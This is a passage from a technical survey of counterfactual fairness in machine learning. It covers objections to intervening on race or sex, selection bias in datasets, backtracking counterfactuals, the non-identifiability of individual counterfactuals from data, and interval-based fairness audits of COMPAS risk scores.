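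The result fails if race changes everyone's test score by the same amount c, because cut-offs that differ by c are then fair. The applicant example has this form, so the score 2E + I − 11A can be counterfactually fair and still distinguish between applicants. With a single test score, a constant shift also violates the first theorem's condition on joint distributions, since a person's value in one group determines their value in the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such shifts to be rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. A law school that adopted the Fair Add predictor would have to argue that race does shift its own students' scores by a constant amount.

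Defenders of causal criteria can dispute how the college measures value. Kusner and colleagues argue that if discrimination has influenced an outcome, a fair decision should not aim at that outcome. In the college example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect preparation and therefore graduation, so a policy that produces fewer graduates is not necessarily worse. Silva likewise treats value judgments as a necessary input to the criterion. But this reply addresses only graduation, and the policies that produce more graduates also admit more students from the underrepresented group. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) agrees that a measure of value can be unfair, yet describes a case in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness seems intuitively unfair.

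Another reply is that u(x) depends only on who gets in. Someone who believes that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race cares about the reason for a rejection, and no function of this form can represent that. Nilforoshan and colleagues favour judging policies by their consequences, with any preference for diversity included in the measure of value. They concede that this is hard in practice, since the college would have to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people want from them.

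## Whether race or sex can be intervened on

Every counterfactual record so far has come from setting A to another value and running the remaining equations. This assumes that a person's race or sex can meaningfully be set, and that features such as schooling are effects of race or sex rather than part of what race or sex is. Some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars reject one or both assumptions. If they are right, our applicant's counterfactual record, with 15 years of schooling and an income of 39 thousand, may be no better founded than the flipped record it was meant to correct.

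### No causation without manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something counts as a cause only if an experimenter could manipulate it. A drug qualifies because a doctor can give it to a patient or withhold it, but race does not because nobody can assign an applicant a race. By this rule, do(A = 1) has no meaning when A is race, and neither does the 15 years of schooling that a program returns for it.

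Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) explain in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that Holland meant manipulations that an experimenter could specify and carry out. Pearl and the philosopher Clark Glymour reject this restriction, since practical limits on what people can do are no reason to deny that something is a cause. Nobody can move the moon, for instance, but it causes the tides. Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended the same position in a 2014 commentary, "Race and Sex Are Causes". Kusner and colleagues cite it when they argue that we can call unfairness real only because we believe in causal chains from race or sex to the outcome, whether or not anyone could manipulate race or sex. For example, saying that a lender refused an applicant because of her race is a causal claim.

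This reply shows that an impossible intervention can still be meaningful, but it does not specify the intervention. We know from physics what moving the moon would involve, but it is much less clear what would have to change for an applicant to have been of another race. Kusner and colleagues answer that an intervention on race at a particular time is a "notational shortcut" for many specific interventions. Each may be feasible alone even if nobody could perform them all together. For our applicant, they might include a different name, a different school and different treatment by employers.

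The counterfactual record then depends on the list, as it did on the choice of paths. If the list covers only how employers set pay, the applicant's schooling does not change. An auditor who uses the shorthand should therefore say what it stands for.

### The constructivist objection

*Constructivists* raise another objection, which would remain even if every manipulation were possible. They hold that race and sex, as social categories, consist of practices, relations and shared beliefs rather than a bodily trait common to their members. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, argued in 2019 that the counterfactual causal model is therefore the wrong tool for detecting discrimination. Her paper with Lily Hu applies the argument to causal graphs.

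Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge *modularity*, the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which someone could alter without disturbing the others. We relied on it earlier when do(E = 16) replaced the schooling equation and left the income equation alone. Modularity makes sense only if the variables stand for distinct things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the problem with religion. A graph could show Catholicism causing belief in the infallibility of the Pope, or the belief causing Catholicism, but neither arrow seems right, because the belief is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They call this a *constitutive* relation. If all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a temple, a modular graph would imply that Catholicism was otherwise unchanged. They compare this with removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and asking how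 the water now behaves, when the removal has left a hydroxide ion with different properties.

The argument about sex has the same form. In the causal graph of the Berkeley admissions case, an arrow runs from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this arrow is a mistake, because the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, and a thing does not cause its own parts.

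To support the claim that sex includes such expectations, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because earlobes have no social significance. If society began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, discriminating against them would become a serious matter, and belonging to that group would mean more than having a physical trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong only because sex already involves such patterns.

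The objection denies the second premise of the argument against flipping, that schooling is downstream of race or sex. But if schooling and treatment by others partly constitute race, changing the entry for race and keeping the rest still does not describe the same person as a member of another race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most interpretations of audit studies make the same mistake. They propose diagrams that show what constitutes a category, so that people can debate which ways of acting on it are wrong, but they give no procedure for computing a record or a decision from such a diagram. An auditor who agrees with them could still compare groups by pairing their members without a causal model, as De Lara and colleagues do.

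A defender of causal models can reply that the argument confuses a category with its members. Having 13 years of schooling is not what puts our applicant in group 0, since other members have 10 or 18. The applicant's own schooling can therefore be an effect of membership even if the general pattern of schooling is part of what the group is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, but they answer that causal graphs are supposed to describe general dependencies, which individual exceptions do not change. This seems a strong objection to using a graph to predict a society in which the groups no longer differ in schooling. It is weaker against a question about one applicant in society as it is, because moving one person between groups does not change the general pattern. The defender still has to explain what moving that person would involve.

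Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that any acceptable theory of race allows race to be varied counterfactually. They consider three theories. Biological essentialists define races by inherited features such as skin colour. One could imagine changing these features, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard the theory as scientifically outdated and liable to strengthen harmful associations. Sceptics deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that it can't be varied counterfactually apart from that purpose. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the biological theory.

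Kasirzadeh and Smart also reject Kusner and colleagues' suggestion that researchers can intervene on the perception of race, because no universally agreed perception exists. An audit does not need an agreed perception, since it measures how particular employers respond to particular names. The lack of agreement matters more for a model that generates an applicant's counterfactual schooling, because the model has to represent how teachers, neighbours and employers perceived that person over many years. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what is lost when race is treated as a variable.

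### Components, signals and equal conditions

Several replies accept that nobody can change race as a whole and look for something related that people can change. In 2016, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. They agree with constructivists that race is composite but deny that this rules out causal questions, because a researcher can study one element at a time. To generate data this way, a researcher replaces the sensitive attribute A with a named component. An auditor might change the neighbourhood where an applicant grew up and recompute the features that depend on it. The resulting record is counterfactual only for neighbourhood, so it would be an overstatement to call it the applicant's record as a member of another race.

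In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger focuses on signals of race, such as the names in correspondence studies. Weinberger uses them to explain why causal talk about race makes sense in some settings and is problematic in others, while well-designed experiments can still detect at least some kinds of discrimination. According to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, many epidemiologists think that race does not correspond to a well-defined intervention, but some make an exception for studies that randomise the race of fictitious patients and compare how clinicians treat them. The signal approach supports the flip test but gives no reason to recompute an applicant's schooling.

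In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) interpret the coefficient on race in a regression that also includes early-life socioeconomic status. Under suitable conditions, they interpret it as the racial inequality that would remain if early socioeconomic conditions had the same distribution in every group. The hypothetical intervention changes those conditions rather than anyone's race.

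The applicant example shows what this means for individual records, with schooling in place of early socioeconomic status. Average income differs between the groups by 7 thousand, and a regression of income on A and schooling gives A a coefficient of 3, so equalising schooling would reduce the gap to 3 thousand. One way to equalise it is to give everyone in group 0 two more years. Our applicant, still in group 0, would then have 15 years of schooling and an income of 36 thousand. Giving group 0 one more year and group 1 one year less would leave the same gap, but the applicant would have 14 years and earn 34 thousand. The regression coefficient supports a claim about the groups under either policy, but an individual's record depends on which policy is specified.

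VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context, assuming someone could hypothetically manipulate all of these. This is close to the shorthand of Kusner and colleagues, but it specifies which factors are included.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to questions about a world with equal conditions because the answers may not show whether a practice discriminates in the actual world. That objection is fair for lawsuits, but someone choosing between a schools programme and tighter supervision of lenders would want to know how much of the gap each could remove.

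### When the attribute begins to act

A modeller who accepts an intervention on race or sex still has to decide when it happens. If it happens at conception, almost everything in a person's file comes later and may be affected by it. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that in many problems demographic attributes influence all or nearly all recorded features. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes the epidemiologists Kaufman and Cooper, who take a similar view. They argue that a person's race is fixed before anyone measures their social, physiological or psychological status, so in a racially stratified society race affects all of these.

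At the other extreme, the intervention takes place when the applicant submits the form. Schooling and income are already settled, so the counterfactual record is the original record with only the sensitive attribute flipped. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that a law school asking about a change at this stage has no reason to recompute grades or test scores. If our applicant instead changed groups on leaving school, income would rise but schooling would stay the same.

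An early date makes it harder to treat race as a root attribute, because a child's race depends on the parents, and the parents also influence the child's schooling. Let M be the mother's group, and suppose that half of the two-year difference in schooling comes from M, through family wealth and the neighbourhood at birth:

E = 12 + M + A + U_E

Our applicant has M = 0, A = 0 and U_E = 1, which again gives 13 years of schooling. Setting A to 1 and keeping the mother's value, M, at 0 gives 14 years and an income of 37 thousand. Setting both to 1 gives 15 years and 39 thousand.

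If only the applicant's race (A) is sensitive, a lender could use the mother's race (M) to set interest rates and still satisfy the definition of counterfactual fairness, because M is not downstream of A. Kusner and colleagues attribute this result to the choice of sensitive attributes. They say the set should normally be closed under ancestry, so if the mother's race is a cause of the applicant's race, it belongs in the set too. Researchers call this requirement *ancestral closure*.

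Fawkes and colleagues doubt that the requirement solves the problem for race. The mother's race was associated with the wealth, education and neighbourhood of her own parents, so the same problem arises a generation earlier. However many generations the modeller includes, the graph begins with families who already differ by race for reasons outside the model. Treating sex as a root attribute, unlike race, is a reasonable approximation in the general population, because a child's sex is roughly random and has little to do with the parents' circumstances.

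In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately give the sensitive attribute a cause, an unrecorded variable that also influences the outcome and that they use to predict it. Because this variable is upstream of the attribute, intervening on the attribute changes neither the variable nor its contribution to the prediction. But under ancestral closure, the variable would also be sensitive, so part of the reported gain in fairness may come from its position in the graph.

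### Selection into the data

Even an attribute that is random at birth can stop being a root attribute once we look only at the people in a dataset. Return to the original equation, E = 12 + 2A + U_E, and suppose that U_E is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability in both groups. Schooling is then 10, 12 or 14 years in group 0 and 12, 14 or 16 in group 1. A lender's data include only people with at least 14 years:

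| U_E | Schooling in group 0 | In the data? | Schooling in group 1 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | no | 12 | no |
| 0 | 12 | no | 14 | yes |
| 2 | 14 | yes | 16 | yes |

Everyone from group 0 in the data has U_E = 2, while people from group 1 have an average of 1, so the background factor now depends on A. A modeller who ignores this sees average schooling of 14 and 15 years, concludes that A adds one year, and gives every recorded member of group 0 a counterfactual schooling of 15 years instead of the correct 16. Half of the recorded members of group 1 would have had 12 years of schooling in group 0 and would not have appeared in the data.

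Fawkes and colleagues describe a similar case at law schools. Suppose a disability halves the time a student can study each day. Someone with the disability who still earns the grades to apply is probably exceptional, and would have outperformed most applicants without it. But if a model treats the disability as a root attribute, its counterfactual for this person is an average applicant without the disability. Treating sex as a root attribute likewise implies that the men who applied to law school would, as women, have had the same grades and test scores as the women who applied. In the 1950s, many male applicants would not have gone to college had they been women.

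Fawkes and colleagues derive a condition for when selection does no harm. They assume that the attribute is a root attribute in the whole population, which is why they restrict the analysis to sex. Let D = 1 mean that a person is in the data. A model that treats the attribute as a root attribute and the background factors as independent can be correct for the selected people only if

P(D = 1 | x, a) / P(D = 1 | a) = P(D_{A←a′} = 1 | x, a) / P(D = 1 | a′)

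for every record x that occurs in group a. The left side is the person's chance of being in the data relative to the average for their group. The right side is the chance they would have had with the other attribute, relative to the average for the other group. In the example, a member of group 0 with 14 years of schooling has 1 / (1/3) = 3 on the left and 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 on the right, so the condition fails.

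Nobody can observe the counterfactual chance on the right, but it cannot exceed 1. The condition therefore requires

P(D = 1 | x, a) ≤ P(D = 1 | a) / P(D = 1 | a′)

which researchers can sometimes check. In the Adult dataset, a widely used extract from American census records, women's rate of inclusion is about 0.475 times men's. The extract took everyone in the census who met certain fixed criteria, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who meets the criteria is certain to be included, and 1 is greater than 0.475. No model of the assumed kind can therefore give the right counterfactuals for sex in these data. Fawkes and colleagues note that this undermines the census experiments of Nabi and Shpitser and of Chiappa and Gillam, because the data do not meet the conditions that guarantee their path-specific effects are identifiable.

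For the law school data the corresponding limit is 0.753, and nobody has shown that any kind of woman had a higher chance of inclusion than that. But passing this check is not evidence that the model is right. Fawkes and colleagues instead argue from the graph that, because the chance of applying to law school depends on grades and test scores, selecting applicants normally links sex to the background factors behind those scores. This does not happen if the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it, or in the unlikely case that the influences on selection cancel exactly.

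A predictor that is counterfactually fair under the mistaken model is only guaranteed to satisfy demographic parity in the data. In the example above, a lender who scores people by their true U_E is counterfactually fair, but the average score is 2 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. Forcing these averages to match would penalise group 0 for having had to overcome more to get into the data.

### Changing the background instead of the attribute

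*Backtracking Counterfactuals*, by von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, offers a way to ask about another race or sex without an intervention. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps all the equations, including the one for A that an intervention would override, and changes the background factors until they produce the desired value. Suppose a court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two riflemen shoot a prisoner. Would the prisoner have lived if one rifleman had not fired? Under an intervention, only that rifleman holds his fire, so the other still kills the prisoner. Under backtracking, the rifleman's not firing must have a cause within the model. The only possible cause is that the court gave no order, in which case neither rifleman fires and the prisoner lives.

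We can test the idea on the applicant whose schooling depends partly on the mother's group. Let the background factor U_M determine the mother's group, and let U_A record whether the child's group differs from hers, perhaps because the father belongs to the other group. The actual applicant has U_M = 0 and U_A = 0. Two changes would put the applicant in group 1 with everything else in the background the same:

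| Change in the background | M | A | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U_A becomes 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 37 |
| U_M becomes 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 39 |

The first row gives the same result as setting A alone, and the second gives the same result as setting A and M together. Backtracking therefore leaves open whether to include the mother's race. To choose between the rows or average them, the modeller must supply a *backtracking conditional*, a probability for each alternative background given the actual one. If the probability is 0.8 for a different mother's group and 0.2 for a different U_A, the expected schooling is 14.8 years. de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, stress that observational data do not generally determine these probabilities.

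The usual approach favours backgrounds close to the actual one, but Kasirzadeh and Smart warn that similarity between possible worlds is vague. Most people agree that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world in which the button failed would be much more like ours.

Unrestricted backtracking also lets U_E change, so the applicant might lose the parents who insisted on university, even though those parents have nothing to do with group membership. To avoid this, de Aguas and Jullum let the modeller choose which background factors may change and hold the others fixed. If only U_A may change, the answer is 14 years, and if only U_M may change, it is 15. If only U_E may change, there is no answer, because nothing about the applicant's later schooling could have changed their group. An intervention always produces an answer because it overrides the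 equation for A.

Backtracking avoids some of the earlier objections. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that changing a background factor does not count as an intervention, so Holland's rule does not obviously apply. The modeller also does not have to decide whether race causes schooling, because *Backtracking Counterfactuals* proves that models give the same answers whenever they produce the same records from the same background factors, even if one has an arrow from race to schooling and another has only a common cause. The social patterns that constructivists emphasise also stay in place. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention the dispute over race and gender as a reason to apply the method to fairness, but leave that application for future work.

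The drawback is that the counterfactual applicant no longer shares all of the actual applicant's background factors, which made them the same person in the original definition. The counterfactual applicant has a different mother or father, and someone could reasonably ask whether a different child would have been born. Psychological experiments cited in the same paper suggest that people tend to backtrack when asked what would have caused a counterfactual situation, but mostly not when asked about its effects, such as whether a female applicant would have got the loan as a man.

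## What observed data leave undetermined

Suppose everyone agrees that an intervention on sex makes sense, that sex is a root attribute and that it influences schooling. The auditor still needs an equation for schooling, and would normally estimate it from data. But different equations can fit the same data perfectly and still give different answers for what would have happened to a particular person.

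Let X be a test score, measured from the average of group 0, and let U be a background factor with a standard normal distribution. Compare two models:

shift model: X = 2A + U

mirror model: X = 2A + (1 − 2A)U

In group 0, both models give X = U. In group 1, the shift model gives 2 + U and the mirror model gives 2 − U. Because −U has the same distribution as U, both models make the group 1 scores normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. More records therefore cannot distinguish the models. An experiment that randomly assigned people to groups could not do so either, because it would produce the same two distributions.

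A person with A = 0 and X = 1 must have U = 1. In group 1, this person would have scored 3 under the shift model, higher than 84% of the group, but 1 under the mirror model, higher than only 16%.

Whether a predictor is counterfactually fair can also depend on which of the two models is used. The predictor X − 2A gives a prediction of 1 for this person. Under the shift model, the counterfactual prediction is 3 − 2 = 1. The actual and counterfactual predictions match for everyone else too, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. Under the mirror model, this person's counterfactual prediction is 1 − 2 = −1, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

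The mirror model is admittedly contrived, since whatever helps a person in group 0 would have to hurt them equally in group 1. But there are many less extreme alternatives. Let W be another standard normal background factor, independent of U, and let

X = U in group 0

X = 2 + ρU + √(1 − ρ²)W in group 1

for some ρ between −1 and 1. The variance in group 1 is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so the data look the same for every ρ. The expected counterfactual score of someone with X = 1 is 2 + ρ. The shift model has ρ = 1 and the mirror model has ρ = −1. If ρ = 0, a person's score says nothing about how they would have done in the other group. A value of 0.8 would be quite plausible if most influences on the score worked alike in both groups and a few did not, and no amount of data could distinguish it from 1.

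*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that such ambiguity is the norm. Pearl's hierarchy has three levels, which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. For almost every structural causal model, some other model agrees with it on everything at one level but disagrees with it at a higher level. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. To show that experiments do not settle counterfactuals, the proof takes two settings of the background factors that lead to different outcomes under some intervention, and swaps those outcomes with a small probability. This changes which people get each outcome but not how many do.

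In one of their examples, a drug trial finds that half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, but for a patient who took the drug and died, the chance of surviving without it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Data do sometimes determine counterfactuals, as they would if everyone in group 0 scored exactly 0 and everyone in group 1 scored exactly 2. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that experiments can also determine all counterfactuals in some models with infinitely many possible values. The theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues means that somebody has to supply assumptions that the data do not contain, but they do not take it to rule out causal inference.

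### What a root attribute settles

If A is a root attribute, the background factors have the same distribution in both groups. It follows that

P(X_{A←1} | A = 0) = P(X_{A←1} | A = 1) = P(X | A = 1)

The first equality holds because U is independent of A, and the second because members of group 1 already have A = 1. The counterfactual records of group 0 therefore have the same distribution as the actual records of group 1, which an auditor can observe. The auditor still does not know the *pairing*, a rule that assigns each member of one group a counterpart in the other, or several counterparts, each with a probability. Mathematicians call this rule a coupling.

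Some quantities, such as the average change in score for group 0, do not depend on the pairing. That change is the difference between the group averages, which is 2 in both the shift and the mirror model. The equation also provides a test for any method of generating counterfactual records. Flipped records fail it whenever the groups differ in their distributions of schooling and income, because flipping leaves group 0's distribution unchanged. But passing the test does not show that each record is the right counterfactual for its person, since a program that gave each member of group 0 the record of a randomly chosen member of group 1 would also pass.

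The test can also rule out an equation. The schooling equation in the applicant example, for instance, shifts everyone's schooling by the same number of years. It would be wrong if schooling had a standard deviation of two years in group 0 and three in group 1, because such a shift cannot turn one distribution into the other.

### Keeping a person's rank

A common way to choose a pairing is to assume that people would keep their rank. Suppose X = f(A, U), where U is a single background factor, independent of A, and f strictly increases with U in both groups. Let F₀(x) be the share of group 0 with a value of x or less, and define F₁ in the same way for group 1. We assume that both functions are continuous and strictly increasing. A person with background factor u has x = f(0, u) in group 0 and would have had x′ = f(1, u) in group 1. Then

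F₀(x) = P(f(0, U) ≤ f(0, u)) = P(U ≤ u)

F₁(x′) = P(f(1, U) ≤ f(1, u)) = P(U ≤ u)

The right-hand sides are equal, so

x′ = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x))

The auditor finds the person's percentile in group 0 and looks up the value at the same percentile in group 1. A score of 1 is at the 84th percentile of group 0, so it maps to 3, the 84th percentile of group 1. If years of schooling are normally distributed with mean 12 and standard deviation 2 in group 0, and with mean 14 and standard deviation 3 in group 1, the formula becomes x′ = 14 + 1.5(x − 12). Someone in group 0 with 13 years of schooling would have had 15.5 in group 1, and someone with 16 would have had 20.

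The auditor does not need to know f or U, and replacing U with any increasing function of U gives the same answer. But the answer does depend on the direction of U's effect. In the mirror model, f decreases with U in group 1, so F₁(x′) = 1 − F₀(x), and a person at the 84th percentile moves to the 16th.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, prove this result for a single feature and credit it to a 2020 paper by Lu and colleagues. They also use a pair of models much like the shift and mirror models to warn against learning causal equations with neural networks. Training fits a network to the data, and both models fit the data equally well.

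Keeping ranks means that nobody would overtake anybody else. Suppose Anna stayed in school longer than Beth because there was a good girls' school nearby, but Beth would have won a football scholarship as a boy. Had both been boys, Beth might have stayed in school longer than Anna. How often this happens cannot be learned from schooling records.

### Several features, coarse features and hidden causes

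A record with both schooling and income has no obvious rank. One solution is to convert the features one at a time in causal order. The auditor first converts schooling e to e′. The next step is to find the applicant's income rank among members of group 0 with schooling e, and look up the same rank among members of group 1 with schooling e′:

e′ = F⁻¹_{E|A=1}(F_{E|A=0}(e))

i′ = F⁻¹_{I|A=1,E=e′}(F_{I|A=0,E=e}(i))

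This method gives our applicant, who has 13 years of schooling and an income of 32 thousand, a counterfactual 15 years and 39 thousand, the same values the equations gave. It requires an independent background factor for each feature and the correct causal order.

The order matters. Suppose, for example, that U_E and U_I are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 3, and that each year of schooling beyond 12 pays an extra thousand in group 1. A member of group 0 with 14 years of schooling and an income of 29 thousand would have had 16 years and 40 thousand in group 1. An auditor who mistakenly converted income before schooling would get 38 thousand and about 15.5 years. Either procedure, applied to everyone in group 0, reproduces the distribution of group 1 exactly, so the test based on the root attribute cannot detect the mistake.

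Observed data can leave the counterfactual undetermined even when the features have no causal order. Suppose a record contains a reading score and a maths score, equal to (U₁, U₂) in group 0 and (2 + U₁, 2 + U₂) in group 1, where U₁ and U₂ are independent and standard normal. Plotted together, U₁ and U₂ form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. A model that rotates the cloud by 90 degrees in group 1 gives (2 − U₂, 2 + U₁) and fits the data just as well. A person in group 0 with scores of (1, 0) is better than average at reading. In group 1 they would have scored (3, 2) under the original model, but (2, 3) under the rotated one, which makes them better than average at maths instead. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman use rotations to construct such alternatives for models with several background factors. The exception is a model whose output does not change under rotation,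 which could be rewritten with fewer factors.

Coarse features cause a different problem. A yes-or-no entry for a degree narrows a person's rank only to a range, so in the threshold example, someone without a degree had only a 4/7 chance of having one in the counterfactual.

Hidden common causes invalidate the derivation because they make P(U ≤ u) differ between the two groups. If U averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, scores in group 1 average 3 under the shift model. The formula then converts a score of 1 to 4, but the correct counterfactual score is still 3.

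### Invertible models

In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) study models in which each feature is an invertible function of its background factor, given its causes. In such a model, a complete record determines every background factor. The class includes equations that add the background factor to a function of the causes, and equations in which the causes also scale the background factor.

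They prove that two invertible models give the same counterfactuals exactly when a single invertible function, the same for all values of the causes, converts the background factor of one into that of the other. To convert between the shift and mirror models, we keep U unchanged in group 0 and reverse its sign in group 1. This conversion depends on A, so the two models give different counterfactuals.

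They also give three sets of conditions under which the counterfactuals are *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely.

| Setting | Independence assumption | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause | U is independent of the feature's causes | One-dimensional U that acts in the same direction for all values of the causes |
| Instrument | U is independent of the instrument, which affects the feature only through its causes | The same condition on U; smooth functions; an instrument with a strong influence and at least as many values as the causes |
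| Recorded common cause Z | U is independent of the causes among people with the same Z | Smooth functions; a Z that changes the distribution of U enough; U may have several dimensions |

A lottery for university places might serve as an instrument for the effect of schooling on income. It is hard to think of an instrument for the effect of race or sex on schooling, because it would have to change a person's race or sex and affect their schooling only through that change.

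The setting with Z does not require U to act in one direction. Suppose Z is parents' education, recorded in the file, and that it raises U by the same amount in both groups. Members of group 1 with educated parents then score higher than the group's other members in the shift model, but lower in the mirror model. The data can therefore distinguish the models, provided that parents' education affects the score only through U. The comparison could mislead if educated parents gave extra help to sons but not to daughters.

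Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested their methods on a video-streaming simulator, which can compute the true counterfactuals. They estimated how fast a video segment would have downloaded at a different picture quality. A common method replays the recorded speeds as if quality had no effect on them, which is the same shortcut as flipping an attribute. Their methods' mean squared error was 4.1% of that method's when quality was chosen at random and there was no hidden common cause, 10.0% with an instrument, and 10.4% with a recorded common cause. Nobody can run this comparison on job applicants, because their counterfactual records are unknown.

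Later work extends these results to features with several dimensions. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) gives conditions under which every counterfactual question about a model has a unique answer. It assumes a known causal order, independent background factors and functions that are *triangular* and *monotone*. Triangular means that the first component of a feature depends on only the first component of its background factor, the second on only the first two, and so on. Monotone means that each component responds to its own background component in the same direction, whatever the values of the causes. For the reading and maths scores, these assumptions rule out the rotation, but only because the modeller has decided which score comes first. The theorem also assumes strictly positive densities, so it does not cover yes-or-no entries. *Counterfactual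 Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) instead uses optimal transport to define monotonicity in several dimensions.

### Reporting a range

An auditor who does not want to assume a pairing can report every answer that the data allow. Suppose 30% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 succeed at something, such as getting a degree, and A is a root attribute. Let s be the share of people who would succeed in either group. Then 0.7 − s would succeed only in group 1 and 0.3 − s only in group 0. Neither share can be negative, and the shares of everyone who succeeds in at least one group cannot add up to more than 1:

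s + (0.7 − s) + (0.3 − s) = 1 − s ≤ 1

So s lies between 0 and 0.3. The people in group 0 who fail make up 0.7 of the group, and 0.7 − s of the group would have succeeded in group 1. The chance that a failure would have been a success is therefore

(0.7 − s) / 0.7

which ranges from 4/7, when s = 0.3, to 1, when s = 0. The extremes describe quite different populations:

| Per 100 people | Succeed in both | Only in group 0 | Only in group 1 | In neither |
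|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 4/7 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Upper bound, 1 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

The threshold example, in which nobody would lose a degree by moving to group 1, gives the lower bound. If success in one group were independent of success in the other, s would be 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the chance would be 0.7. An auditor can therefore conclude, without knowing the pairing, that someone who failed in group 0 would more likely than not have succeeded in group 1. The data don't support a comparable conclusion about those who succeeded in group 0, because their chance of also succeeding in group 1 is s/0.3, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

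More records of the same kind would not narrow this range, but another feature might. Suppose half of each group have educated parents, A does not influence parents' education, and A remains independent of the background factors within each half. Among people with educated parents, 50% of group 0 and 90% of group 1 succeed; among the rest, 10% and 50% do. Repeating the calculation within each half and averaging over the members of group 0 who failed leaves the lower bound at 4/7 but reduces the upper bound from 1 to 5/7.

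For models too complicated for such arithmetic, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose searching for the worst case. They train one neural network on the data, then train a second to fit the data equally well while producing counterfactuals as different as possible from the first's. In an example with one monotone background factor, the second network's fit worsened as soon as its counterfactuals began to differ, as the theorem predicts. In an example with two background factors, the second network kept fitting well until the mean squared difference between the two sets of counterfactuals reached about 1. On their scale, 1 is also the average squared difference between a person's actual and counterfactual features, so the first network's counterfactuals could be as wrong as if every feature had been left unchanged.

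Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate ranges for fairness measures in audits with categorical data. They prove that a limited number of values for each hidden background factor is enough to reproduce the data together with any one counterfactual probability, such as 17 values for four yes-or-no features that share hidden causes. Their program samples thousands of models consistent with the records, calculates the fairness measure in each, and reports an interval that contains 95% of the results.

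They applied it to COMPAS risk scores and asked how the chance of a high score would change if a female defendant had been male:

| Charge | Prior charges | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | Two or fewer | 0.079 to 0.474 |
| Felony | Two or fewer | −0.063 to 0.310 |
| Misdemeanour | More than two | −0.356 to 0.066 |
| Felony | More than two | −0.408 to −0.020 |

Two of the four intervals include zero, and all are more than 35 percentage points wide. They also depend partly on the prior probability the program assigns to each model, so they are not worst-case bounds. In the degree example, a program that assigned a very low prior probability to reversals of rank would report an interval close to 4/7, although any value up to 1 is consistent with the data.

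### Several possible graphs

The result for race shows how much such an interval depends on the causal graph. African-American defendants received high scores about 25 percentage points more often than others. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm to infer possible graphs from the data, then removed arrows that they considered impossible. This left no causal path from race to the score, so the counterfactual effect of race was exactly zero and COMPAS counted as counterfactually fair. Under this graph, hidden common causes accounted for the whole gap, with an interval from 0.235 to 0.277.

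Rho and colleagues consider this gap unfair anyway and suggest zip code as one of the hidden variables. But where a person lives is more plausibly an effect of their race than a cause of it. If it is an effect, the graph lacks a path from race to the score, and the zero comes from that omission.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* uses COMPAS records to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, though about three newly trained classifiers rather than the original scores. Its method resamples the data many times, infers the possible graphs from each sample, fits linear equations to every graph and repeats the audit with each set. Race, age and sex had to come before all other features in every graph. Changing white defendants to African-American switched between 26.5% and 42.2% of their "will not reoffend" predictions to "will reoffend", depending on the classifier.

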